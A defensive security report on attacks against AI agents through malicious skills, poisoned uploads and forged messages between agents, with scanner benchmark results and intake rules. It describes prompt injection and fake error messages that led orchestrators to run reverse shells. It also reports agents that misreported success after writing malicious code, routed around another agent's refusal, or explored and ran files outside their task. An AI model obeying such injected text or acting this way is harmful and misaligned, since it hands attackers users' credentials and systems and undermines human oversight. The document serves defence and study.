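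In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the file and found no malicious code. The skill's instructions were for the agent to follow Stitch's online documentation, install whatever was missing and avoid bothering the user with technical details. An honest developer might write the same instructions for a new product. The only problem was the link, which led to a website AIR controlled instead of Google's.

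At first, the link led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR changed the page after many people had installed the skill, adding instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some in companies. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR had a reason to publicise a large one because it was about to launch a marketplace for checked skills. The method doesn't depend on the number. Hoppe found that the file was still available in September.

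Pinning the skill's version would not have helped, because the skill and its digest were the same before and after the attack. The reviewers had approved an address, and the agent used whatever content was there at the time.

Other attackers change the skill itself. The security company Zenity found a campaign on the registry skills.sh in which attackers published harmless copies of existing skills, waited for people to install them, and then added instructions to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these skills had 1.7 million installations, although this doesn't mean 1.7 million different users. One skill entered the registry's top 150, according to Zenity. Pinning the harmless version would have protected anyone who had installed it. The registry's owner removed the skills it knew about, but copies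 remain on users' machines until someone deletes them.

Refusing every skill that uses an external package or web address would exclude about half of public skills. The security company PromptArmor found that 52.1% of 1,046,413 public skills used one. A company that needs only a few skills can instead copy the packages and web content they refer to.

### A procedure for documents and skills

1. **Treat a document's text as data.** Render the PDF in isolation, then give the pages to a model that has no tools. Have it fill in fixed fields, such as the model's claimed error and the dates of the test data. Ordinary code should check that each value is plausible and decide what happens next. A false number can still get through, but a sentence can't trigger a tool call. Keep free-text summaries away from agents that have more permissions.
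2. **Review a skill as a program.** Read the raw `SKILL.md` after removing invisible characters and long runs of blank lines. Check whether the scripts do what the instructions claim, and whether both fit the skill's stated purpose. Question any instruction to keep something from the user.
3. **Bundle everything the skill refers to.** Download the web pages, packages and scripts, review them, and store them with the skill. Change the links to point to these copies and record a digest of the whole folder. Block other network access while the skill runs. If it can't work without a live web page, a person should approve that address and accept that its content may change.
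4. **Grant permissions to each skill separately.** A skill that formats charts needs one folder of data and no passwords. The harness should enforce this limit for the scripts and also for the agent's own tool calls while it follows the skill. Make memory files and instruction files such as AGENTS.md read-only unless a person approves a change.
5. **Ask again after every update.** If the digest changes, suspend the skill's permissions and show the reviewer exactly what is different, including changes to the stored copies of outside pages. When removing a skill, delete the installed copy too and check the agent's memory for anything it left behind.

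## Deciding which uploads to accept

An intake service identifies, unpacks and inspects a file, then decides whether to accept it. Every check can pass a harmful file or stop a harmless one, so the service has to weigh the risks of both mistakes.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that an upload is malicious, given everything the service knows about it. Let L be the loss from accepting a malicious upload, and V the value lost by rejecting a harmless one. Accepting costs p · L on average, and rejecting costs (1 − p) · V. The service should therefore accept the upload when

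p < V ÷ (V + L)

Suppose a good forecasting model is worth $1,000 to the company. If the process that opens the upload holds cloud keys, an attack might cost $1 million, so the company should accept the file only if p, the probability that it is malicious, is below about 0.1%. If the process is isolated and holds nothing valuable, an attack might cost $5,000, and the limit rises to about 17%. These amounts are invented to illustrate why the same file can be acceptable in one process and unacceptable in another.

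### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching digest | These bytes are the ones that someone recorded earlier | Whether those bytes were harmless |
| Valid signature | The holder of a particular key signed these bytes | Whether the signer was honest and still controlled the key |
| Build attestation | A named build process produced this file | Whether the source code and the build process were harmless |
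| Publisher identity | Which account uploaded the file | Who controlled the account |
| Popularity | A counter reached a certain number | Who or what raised it |
| Clean scan | One tool's rules matched nothing | Anything the rules don't cover |

The value of a digest check depends on where the reference digest came from. If an attacker publishes a file and its digest on the same page, a match shows only that the download was complete. A digest that the intake service recorded after its own review is much more useful, because the next agent can use it to confirm that the file hasn't changed since then. A match with the digest of known malware is almost conclusive, but an attacker can avoid a match by changing one byte, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that a file is safe.

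A publisher's identity is more useful for rejecting a file than for accepting it. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 real malicious skills (81%) in *MalSkillBench*. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on ClawHub, where two accounts published 552 of 627 malicious skills (88%). Once one upload from an account proves malicious, a service has good reason to block the rest. A clean record is weaker evidence that a file is safe, because an attacker can steal an established account or its upload token, as happened with LiteLLM.

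### Signatures and attestations in 2026

Newer signing systems often use Sigstore, an open-source service that replaces long-lived keys with certificates that last a few minutes. To get a certificate, a person logs in to an existing account, or an automated build proves which repository it is running for. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. There is no permanent key to steal, but someone who takes over the account can still sign.

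The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a digest of every file in a model's folder, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient's copy of the tool recomputes the digests, so it can detect a changed configuration file or an added Python file as well as altered weights. Signing is voluntary and few public models are signed, so a company that required a signature could not use most public models.

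PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. An attestation is a signed statement that links a package file's digest to the repository and the automated workflow that published it. PyPI checks attestations at upload, but projects don't have to provide them. Pip has not traditionally checked them during installation, so an operator who relies on them should verify them before adding a package to the internal mirror.

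The verifier also has to know whose signature to expect. Anyone can sign a file, so a rule that accepts any valid signature would accept an attacker's. A useful rule specifies the expected signer, such as the release workflow of a specific repository.

A rule like that could have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases if the project had attested its earlier ones, because the attacker bypassed the release workflow. But the attacker had also compromised a tool inside that workflow, and someone with that access might be able to publish through the workflow and obtain a genuine attestation.

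For the forecasting company, signatures are most useful for accountability. The company could require each firm to register a signing identity before submitting anything. An outsider would then have to take over a firm's account to submit a bundle in its name, and the company would know which firm to exclude after an attack.

### Popularity and the fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account named Open-OSS then published the malicious imitation described in the first section. The imitation showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

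HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that 504 of the accounts behind those likes had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits. Another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only 10 fit neither pattern. Some real people choose such names, but hardly in these proportions. HiddenLayer concludes that the attacker almost certainly inflated the figures, though nobody knows how many of the downloads came from real users.

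An agent following the rule "choose the most popular version" could have installed malware that day. Requiring a minimum age of a few days would have protected it, and so would checking that the publisher was `openai`. Reviewing the repository once and recording its digest would have been less reliable, because the start-up script fetched its command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change what the script did without changing the repository.

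The Hacker News (2026) reports that investigators following up the fake OpenAI model found six repositories with a nearly identical script, which another account had uploaded on 24 April, about two weeks earlier. If someone had identified the script in April, a simple search for known malware might have caught the later copy.

### Four ways to scan an upload

Signature matching compares a file with digests and patterns from known malware. (These signatures are unrelated to cryptographic signatures.) The method is fast and rarely flags a harmless file, but it only detects malware that someone has already found.

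Static analysis examines a file's contents without running it. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical static analysis tool for skills. The tool searches for dangerous commands, unusual-looking data and odd combinations of software libraries. It also traces whether a script reads a password, encodes it and sends it over the network, and compares the skill's stated purpose with what its code does. It combines the results into a weighted risk score from 0 to 100 and flags any skill that scores 25 or more.

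A language model reviewing an upload can consider the skill's purpose. For example, a cloud-backup skill has a reason to upload files, while a calculator doesn't. But the model can make mistakes, and an attacker can include text in the file meant to influence its decision.

Dynamic analysis means running an uploaded file in a sandbox and observing what it does. This helps when the file's contents are hard to interpret, but it shows only what the file does during that run.

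### What the tests of scanners found

*MalSkillBench* tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Most of the malicious skills came from a language model, and the researchers checked them by running them in a sandbox. The table shows six of the configurations.

| Scanner | Main method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
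| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

The scanners that used a language model caught far more attacks, but they also flagged many skills that had good reasons to install software or ask for passwords. A high detection rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. For example, Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector that *MalSkillBench* also tested on skills, flagged every malicious skill and all 4,000 harmless ones.

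Results also depend heavily on which attacks are in the test. VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9% when only the 703 real malicious skills were counted. Most of those skills delivered ordinary malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these. It caught only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials.

VirusTotal's four false alarms in 4,000 probably make it look better than it is. The skills treated as harmless were the most downloaded on ClawHub, which already used VirusTotal to screen uploads, so skills that VirusTotal would flag were less likely to be in the sample. Popularity is also an unreliable sign of harmlessness, so some of the false alarms counted against other scanners may have been real attacks.

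Chen and colleagues' static analysis tool caught 62% of the malicious skills in their test. It caught 93% of those that sent data to an attacker, but only 5 of the 12 that manipulated the agent with ordinary language. It caught none of the 11 that destroyed files, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands. With so few examples, the true detection rate for file destruction could still be as high as about 24%.

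Chen and colleagues also scanned the instruction files of 138,133 public skills, and the tool flagged 2,414 (1.75%). Most of the highest-scoring ones they read were legitimate security tools, which normally contain dangerous-looking commands. The scan left out the skills' scripts, so it is weak evidence of how many were malicious.

### One scanner, two very different scores

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner meant to combine the strengths of fixed rules and language models. The scanner lists a skill's sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or contacting a server, and traces how data passes between them. It then uses both rules and a language model to judge the whole chain. This can expose an attack spread over several files, none of which looks malicious alone.

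In the developers' own test, MalSkills caught 92 of 100 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 100 harmless ones. Without the language model's final judgement, it caught 82 malicious skills and flagged 49 harmless ones. Detection ranged from 70% to 95% across the five language models the developers tried.

When Zhao and colleagues ran MalSkills on their own set of 234 skills, it caught 94% of the malicious ones but flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. They used different skills and mostly different language models from the test that found a 5% false-alarm rate, and they were comparing MalSkills with their own scanner, SCS. Both results could be correct, but a company that chose MalSkills for the 5% rate could get a very different rate on its own uploads.

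Large scans of public registries suggest that false alarms may be rarer in ordinary use than in tests. Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills. It flagged 620, of which they confirmed 400 as malicious. The 220 unconfirmed alarms were about 0.15% of the skills scanned, compared with a 5% false-alarm rate in their test. SCS flagged about 24% of the harmless skills in its developers' test. On ClawHub, its unconfirmed alarms were 2.8% of the skills that Zhao and colleagues did not confirm as malicious.

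One likely reason is that both tests took many of their harmless skills from the most popular ones, which tend to do more and so look more dangerous. The large scans don't show how many attacks the tools missed, so they can't replace the smaller tests.

### Running a skill under observation

SkillDetonate, from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives a skill to a real agent in a sandbox and records which files, programs and network connections it uses. When something tries to read a password file, the sandbox supplies a marked substitute. SkillDetonate follows this marker through files, programs and the agent's text. It raises an alarm if the marked data goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

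*Cloak and Detonate* (2026), the paper that introduced the tool, reports these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks caught | 96.7% |
| Real malicious skills caught | 87.3% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 2% |
| Average time for each skill | 153 seconds |

Tracking the marked data mainly prevents false alarms. Without tracking, the tool still caught 95.8% of the synthetic attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 16% because many harmless skills also read sensitive files or use the network.

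Repackaged copies of malicious skills passed most static scanners, according to Help Net Security. SkillDetonate's detection rate stayed roughly the same because the copies still behaved the same way.

The 87.3% detection rate covers only the 622 of 703 real skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers could reproduce in one Linux sandbox. If a company's copy missed all of the other 81, its detection rate would be about 77%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it is based on three alarms in 150 tests of 50 harmless skills, each tested in three versions. Even if all 150 tests were independent, the true rate could be between about 0.4% and 5.7%.

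Most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed did nothing during the test because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Testing with a cautious agent can therefore miss attacks that might work on a different agent. In a preliminary experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a planted secret in 1 of 150 runs with malicious skills, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12 of 236. A scanner that relied on such leaks would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

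Other attacks failed because they needed a server that was no longer running or an account that the sandbox didn't have. An attacker can also make a skill behave harmlessly when it detects a test. Some harmful instructions, such as the earlier one to report malaria incidence as zero, leave nothing suspicious for the sandbox to record.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious uploads are rare. The study of 98,380 skills described earlier confirmed 157 as malicious, which leaves 98,223 presumed harmless. With SkillDetonate's rates, rounded to 87% and 2%, the expected results are:

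- malicious skills caught: 0.87 × 157 ≈ 137
- malicious skills missed: 157 − 137 = 20
- false alarms: 0.02 × 98,223 ≈ 1,964
- share of alarms that are real: 137 ÷ (137 + 1,964) ≈ 6.5%

A company that blocked every flagged skill would reject about 14 harmless ones for each malicious one. Checking each alarm by hand would take about 525 hours at 15 minutes per check.

The next table shows the same two rates applied to other groups of uploads. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the forecasting company receives 200 bundles. Ten of them are malicious, because the company pays for winning models and this attracts attackers.

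| Uploads | Malicious | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98,380 skills | 157 | 137 | 20 | 1,964 | 6.5% |
| 66,157 ClawHub skills | 627 | 545 | 82 | 1,311 | 29% |
| 3,273,389 Hugging Face repositories | 5 | 4 | 1 | 65,468 | 0.007% |
| 200 bundles (supposed) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 70% |

In the Hugging Face row, only about one alarm in 15,000 would be real. The five malicious repositories come from the scan described earlier, and SkillDetonate was built for skills, so the row only illustrates how rarity lowers the share of alarms that are real.

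These results are rough because the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of malicious uploads come from different datasets. The 98,380 skills may also include more malicious ones than the known cases. If there were twice as many, about 12% of the alarms would be real.

A clean result is useful but isn't enough to decide on by itself. In the first row, it lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 627 to about 1 in 4,700, or 0.02%, which is below the 0.1% limit for a process with cloud keys. An alarm raises the chance to 6.5%, which is far above that limit but below the 17% limit for an isolated process.

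For the forecasting company's 200 bundles, a clean result would still leave about a 0.7% chance of a malicious upload. This is too high for the process with cloud keys, even though the scanner is the same. The company should therefore estimate its own attack rate instead of using one from a public registry.

Requiring two scanners to agree before blocking a file would reduce false alarms. If their errors were independent and each had SkillDetonate's rates, together they would catch 119 of the 157 malicious skills and raise only 39 false alarms. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the same harmless features, such as an installation command, can trigger false alarms in both. Blocking a file when either scanner flags it catches more malicious files but raises more false alarms. Some pairs of tools in *MalSkillBench* caught every malicious skill this way, but they also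 flagged most of the harmless ones.

### How ClawHub accepts, warns or blocks

When ClawHub introduced VirusTotal scans in February 2026, it computed a digest of each new skill and looked up the digest in VirusTotal's database. If there was no match, it sent the whole skill to Code Insight, a VirusTotal service that uses a language model. VirusTotal (2026) says this review starts with `SKILL.md` and includes the scripts and other files that `SKILL.md` refers to.

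The verdict determined what happened next, as The Hacker News describes:

| Verdict | Action |
|---|---|
| Benign | Approve automatically |
| Suspicious | Publish with a warning |
| Malicious | Block downloads |

The daily rescans can catch a malicious skill that was approved before the scanner could detect the attack, but they don't remove copies that are already installed. They also don't catch changes to a linked web page, as the AIR demonstration showed. OpenClaw's maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet".

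According to its documentation, ClawHub now treats VirusTotal's results as supporting information and relies on its own reviewer, ClawScan, for the risk analysis. OpenClaw says ClawScan checks whether a skill's powers are disclosed and fit its stated purpose. This should reduce false alarms on useful skills that need to use passwords or run commands. But a ClawHub audit page from May 2026 states that ClawScan doesn't run the skill, so it can't observe behaviour that appears only during use.

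ClawHub can also restrict publishers. OpenClaw says that after a severe finding, ClawHub may hide a publisher's existing skills and hold back new ones until someone reviews the case, and that it can lift the restriction if the finding was a false alarm. Because a few accounts publish most of the known malicious skills, restricting publishers may be more effective than judging each skill separately.

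Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. OpenClaw banned the accounts after receiving the report. Five is a small number for a registry of this size, but it includes only what one group found, so it doesn't show how often the scans fail.

A company that uses ClawHub's verdicts should have its harness install only skills marked "clean" and send the rest to a person. A warning on a web page has no effect on an agent that installs skills through a command. OpenClaw explains that ClawHub also has a "pending" state for skills whose checks haven't finished, and those should go to a person too.

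### A decision table

The forecasting company can combine this evidence with the permissions each file will receive. The table assumes that the file has passed the earlier checks for its type and that a scan found nothing. An alarm moves the file one column to the left until a person reviews it. If a file is confirmed to match known malware, the company rejects it in every case. A signature or attestation from the expected publisher can satisfy a requirement for a known source, but it doesn't replace a review.

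| File type | Isolated, with no credentials or network | Can read company data or change results | Holds credentials or can act on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFs and images | Accept for rendering or rebuilding | Accept the rebuilt copy only | Accept only the checked fields taken from it |
| Safetensors weights | Accept | Accept after testing the exact file | Accept after testing, if a person or fixed rules check the model's outputs before they cause an action |
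| ONNX and GGUF models | Accept | Accept after reviewing the graph or replacing the chat template | Accept only from a known source, with the same review and output checks |
| Pickles | Accept only to convert to safetensors | Reject | Reject |
| Wheels and model repositories with Python code | Accept for evaluation | Accept from a known source after a person's review | Accept only a pinned version from a known source, after a review and a waiting period |
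| Docker images | Accept for evaluation in a virtual machine | Rebuild in-house from reviewed files | Rebuild in-house from reviewed files |
| Skills | Accept for observation | Accept after a person reads the instructions and scripts | Accept only a reviewed, pinned copy with permissions for its one task |
| Other scripts and executables | Accept for observation | Reject | Reject |

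## Passing files between agents

A decision to accept an upload applies to one file in one process. When the file is passed on, the next agent needs information about where it came from and what the decision allowed. Usually that agent receives only a summary, a status message and a reference to the file, all from another agent.

The receiving agent may treat a summary, status message, or reference as reliable because it comes from inside the system. But the summary may repeat sentences from a submitted PDF, the status message may contain text that a submitted program printed, and the reference may point to something the submitter can still change. Sub-agents also carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

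### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The forecasting company's submitters, for example, can't read its cloud storage, but the evaluator can. An attacker could submit a file that tricks the evaluator into copying a stored document into its report. This would require no password or software flaw, because the storage system would allow the evaluator's request as usual.

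An orchestrator plans its next step partly from what other agents found and partly from reports on how their work went, such as error messages. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrates an attack that makes the orchestrator confuse the two by disguising a file's contents as an error message.

A user asks the system about a file, and the orchestrator gives the job to an agent that reads files. The file contains an attacker's program and text that imitates an error, as if the file could be viewed only by running it as a program. The reading agent passes the error on to the orchestrator, which treats it as real and tells another agent, which can run code, to run the file.

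This is a form of prompt injection, but Triedman and colleagues treat it as a separate attack because it targets the coordination between agents, and it can succeed even when each agent would refuse a harmful request.

### How often the attack worked

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three orchestrators: Magentic-One and Selector, which choose the next agent at each step, and Round-Robin, which calls the agents in a fixed order. They used four models, all from 2024. In most tests the attacker's program opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the machine.

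They combined three fake error messages with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times, so a typical figure below comes from 60 trials. In each cell, the first figure is for a malicious file already on the machine, and the second is for a web page that led the system to download one.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
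|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 97% / 58% | 35% / 88% | 97% / 88% | 3% / 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 95% / 65% | 70% / 98% | 70% / 78% | 20% / 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 87% / 73% | 68% / 100% | 77% / 73% | 0% / 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 68% / 62% | 48% / 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 8% / 90% | 0% / 88% | 0% / 14% | 0% / 2% |

Only the combination of AutoGen's Round-Robin, GPT-4o-mini and the web page reached 100%. The paper's introduction gives averages of 45–64% for web pages, but AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files appear to be swapped there. The averages in the table range from just under 50% to just over 75%, depending on the orchestrator.

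Other versions worked less reliably. On AutoGen, a single page holding both the false error and the program succeeded in 0–37% of trials, and a screenshot of the text succeeded in 0–65%. On Crew AI, an attack that collected and exfiltrated personal data succeeded in 3–65%. This attack worked more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini, whichever model the sub-agents used. The stronger orchestrator was probably better at completing the attack's several steps.

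Three baselines help to interpret these numbers:

- **Harmless files and pages.** The systems read them successfully in 86–100% of trials, depending on the model.
- **A direct request from the user to run harmful code.** GPT-4o never did so, and GPT-4o-mini did in 6% of trials. Gemini 1.5 Pro did in 37% and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 41%.
- **Three prompt-injection texts from earlier research.** These succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

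A false error got the OpenAI models to run harmful code, which they mostly did not do when a user asked. The difference is smaller for the Gemini models, which often ran harmful code on request. The last baseline applies only to those three texts, and an attacker could write more effective ones.

### When an agent recognised the danger

An agent's refusal or warning did not always stop the other agents from proceeding. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the program.

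An orchestrator is built to try another route when one fails, and these orchestrators seem to have treated a refusal as an ordinary failure. To prevent this, once any agent flags a file as dangerous, the harness should block the file's digest for every agent until a person has looked at the file.

Triedman and colleagues also saw a system finish describing a harmless file, explore the rest of the folder on its own, and execute a malicious file it found there. An intake service should therefore let an agent see only the files for its current job.

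### Newer models and weaker readers

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested a related weakness in two current coding products, Claude Code and Codex. They measured wrong answers instead of code execution, so their results don't show whether the 2025 attack still works.

They wrote 180 short fictional facts and put the genuine record of each among other files, along with one or more forgeries. Every forgery in the table below had two signs of being fake. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that genuine records had. A strong orchestrator (Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol) either searched the files itself or relied on a report from a cheaper model (Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Terra).

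| Product and forgery | Wrong when the orchestrator reads | Wrong when a cheaper sub-agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 of 180 | 128 of 180 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
| Codex, several forgeries together | 99 of 180 | 122 of 180 |
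| Codex, correction notice | 172 of 180 | 180 of 180 |

Delegation alone did not cause the errors. Where the researchers used the orchestrator's own model as the sub-agent in these products, it made at most one error in 180. But a strong model can also fail, as the last two rows show. When the researchers removed both clues from the correction notice, each product gave the wrong answer at least 173 times out of 180, regardless of which model did the reading.

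A sub-agent's report can omit the detail that would expose a forgery. In Claude Code's test with several forgeries, the orchestrator noticed the missing reference line in all 180 cases when it read the files itself. The sub-agent's report mentioned the missing line in only 96 cases, and the orchestrator still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those.

Wang and Mannby tried three defences on 40 questions, 15 of which the undefended system got wrong. Making the sub-agent quote the original record reduced the errors to 3. A verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1, and having the orchestrator read the record directly reduced them to 0. The sample is too small to rank the defences.

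The last defence conflicts with the earlier advice to keep a submission's free text away from agents with broad permissions. The forecasting company can follow both by using a strong model for the reading step, where the model has no tools.

### Requests from users and requests from agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* compared 18 models available in July 2025. Seventeen installed malware when the instruction came from a user, 15 when it came from a retrieved document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. The paper concludes that models trust other agents more than they trust people.

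The evidence for this is weaker than the totals suggest. A model counted as vulnerable if it complied in any of up to 18 attempts. In the detailed results, the request succeeded for 80 of 108 model-prompt pairs (74%) when it came from the user and 88 (81%) when it came from another agent. The wording also differed, since the user's version pressed the model to act immediately or to ignore what it knew, while the agent's version contained only the command. The receiving model's instructions also said that other agents would call on it. The model may have complied with the agent's version because it looked less suspicious, regardless of who sent it.

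Limiting the tools had a clearer effect. Three models that could use only a network-testing tool did not run the malicious command when another agent relayed it, but they still ran it when it came from a user or a document. When they were given a tool with an option to launch other programs, they also ran the relayed command.

Habdank (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*. The agent ran a simulated lunar habitat, and the attack text tried to persuade it to switch off life support. Habdank kept the text identical and changed how the agent's instructions described the text's source.

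Grok 4.7 switched off life support in all six trials when its instructions described the text as its own assignment, from a source it had orders to obey. It did so in none of the six trials when they described the text as a message from a peer. The setting is extreme, and zero in six trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 40%. Habdank also chose attack texts that had already worked in earlier trials, so these rates are not typical.

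Wang and Mannby found that models were also more likely to adopt a forged report when it arrived as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent (102 of 120 trials, 85%) than when the same report arrived as a message from a peer (18 of 39, 46%). Harnesses commonly deliver sub-agents' reports as tool results, the more persuasive form.

How well an agent resists a peer's unsupported claims also doesn't reliably predict how well it resists forged files. In Wang and Mannby's simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 accepted 91% of claims backed by a forged document and none that a peer merely asserted. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 9% of claims backed by a forged document and 43% of those merely asserted.

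Agents can mislead each other even without an attacker. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that a message from an earlier agent caused the receiver to get 297 of 2,667 questions (11.1%) wrong that it could answer alone. In 77 of the 82 errors the researchers checked, the receiver had copied the sender's specific mistake. The messages helped when the sender was right.

Models also don't reliably recognise who has authority over a task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models tasks in which someone other than the user asked for a change. The models failed 42.2% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The requests came from people, but an agent that obeys a user's colleague may well obey another agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents disclosed 124 email records to someone who wasn't their owner.

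Better labels only partly solve the problem. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that the more a text looked to the model like a user's message, the more often an attack succeeded, even after controlling for the role the text claimed.

### How A2A and MCP carry files

Besides the file's name, media type and bytes or link, described earlier, an Agent2Agent (A2A) message can carry metadata of the sender's own choosing.

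The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model's application to outside tools. A tool can return a file's contents directly or, since the 18 June 2025 version of the specification, as a link. The link may come with a name, description, media type and size. MCP is still changing, so implementers should check the version they use.

| What the receiver gets | How far it can rely on it |
|---|---|
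| Bytes | It can hash and inspect the actual content |
| Link | The content may change after a check |
| Name and description | The sender's text, which may contain instructions |
| Media type | The sender's claim about the format |
| Size | The sender's claim, so the receiver must count the bytes |
| Metadata | The sender's claims, even if an entry reads "scanned: clean" |

A link alone can make the intake agent a confused deputy. An outside agent may send an address that is reachable only from the company's internal network. If the intake agent fetches it, the agent uses the company's permissions to retrieve a private file for the attacker, and the next summary may reveal the file's contents. The service should follow links only to approved outside addresses, fetch each file once, and pass on the stored copy.

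Authentication identifies the agent or server that sent a message, but not the person who made the attached file, which may have been passed along several times before it reached the sender. The protocols leave implementers to scan files, limit their size, record their origin and decide what each recipient may do with them.

Tool descriptions need the same caution. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing the AI Agent* that a model reads an MCP tool's description as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer the model before any file arrives.

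### One bundle and three agents

Suppose a firm submits its four files to the forecasting company. The upload service records which account sent them. The PDF includes the sentence "The model needs network access to load correctly", and the wheel prints a false error when the evaluator imports it.

| Step | What the next agent receives | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Intake to evaluator | "Bundle 7 passed. It needs network access. Files are in `/intake/job7/`." | The submitter wrote the second sentence, and "passed" covered only certain checks |
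| Evaluator to orchestrator | "Evaluation blocked. The setup script needs the storage key." | The wheel printed this message |
| Orchestrator to evaluator | "Run the setup script with this key." | The request began with the submitter |

The request's origin is first lost in the intake agent's summary, which presents the submitter's sentence as a colleague's finding. By the second step, a demand from an unknown firm looks like a routine internal problem. The orchestrator can issue keys and treats the request as a way to help the evaluator, so it becomes the confused deputy.

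A log of who uploaded the bundle would help investigators afterwards. It would not have stopped the orchestrator, which never saw the log.

### A handoff record

The company can attach a short record to every file that moves between agents.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Digest | The SHA-256 hash of this exact file |
| Origin | Firm 12, bundle 7, or the digests of the files it was made from |
| Checks performed | PyPI's ZIP rules passed; malware scan clean on 3 March, with the scanner's version; no person has read the code |
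| Permitted uses | Load in an isolated process without credentials or network access |

The harness should base the record on its own actions, never on an agent's account of them. It should store the records where agents can read but not change them, and recompute the digest before each use. A record from another company is an unverified claim by the sender, even if its signature is valid.

Summaries, logs and error messages also need records of their origin. In the example, the wheel's error message would carry the origin "firm 12, bundle 7", so the harness could trace the demand for a key to an outside source.

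Permissions must never widen as a file moves. If P(f) is the set of permitted uses for a file f, then anything made from files f₁ to fₙ may have at most the uses that they all share:

P(new) ⊆ P(f₁) ∩ … ∩ P(fₙ)

Suppose only a model without tools may read the submitter's PDF, while both that model and the orchestrator may read the company's own report template. Only the model without tools may then read a summary made from both, because the orchestrator isn't allowed to read the PDF. Likewise, an agent that receives a file can do only what both the file's record and the agent's own permissions allow. An orchestrator that can run programs still can't run a file whose record doesn't allow it, even if an error message contains an instruction to run it.

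The winning model eventually needs wider permissions to go into service, but sending it to another agent doesn't grant them. A person, or a fixed rule that the agents can't edit, issues a new record after the model passes the checks for its new use.

### What strict rules cost

Making the records takes little time. At 500 MB a second, hashing a 2 GB model takes four seconds. Human review takes longer. If 20 of the company's 200 bundles needed an exception and each took 15 minutes to review, reviewers would spend five hours on them.

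A more serious objection is that strict rules prevent agents from helping each other. Triedman and colleagues acknowledge that defences might block the flexible planning that makes these systems useful. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) found that replacing agents' messages with neutral ones cut safety violations in risky situations from 22.7% to 6.3%, but also reduced tasks completed safely from 73.2% to 63.2%.

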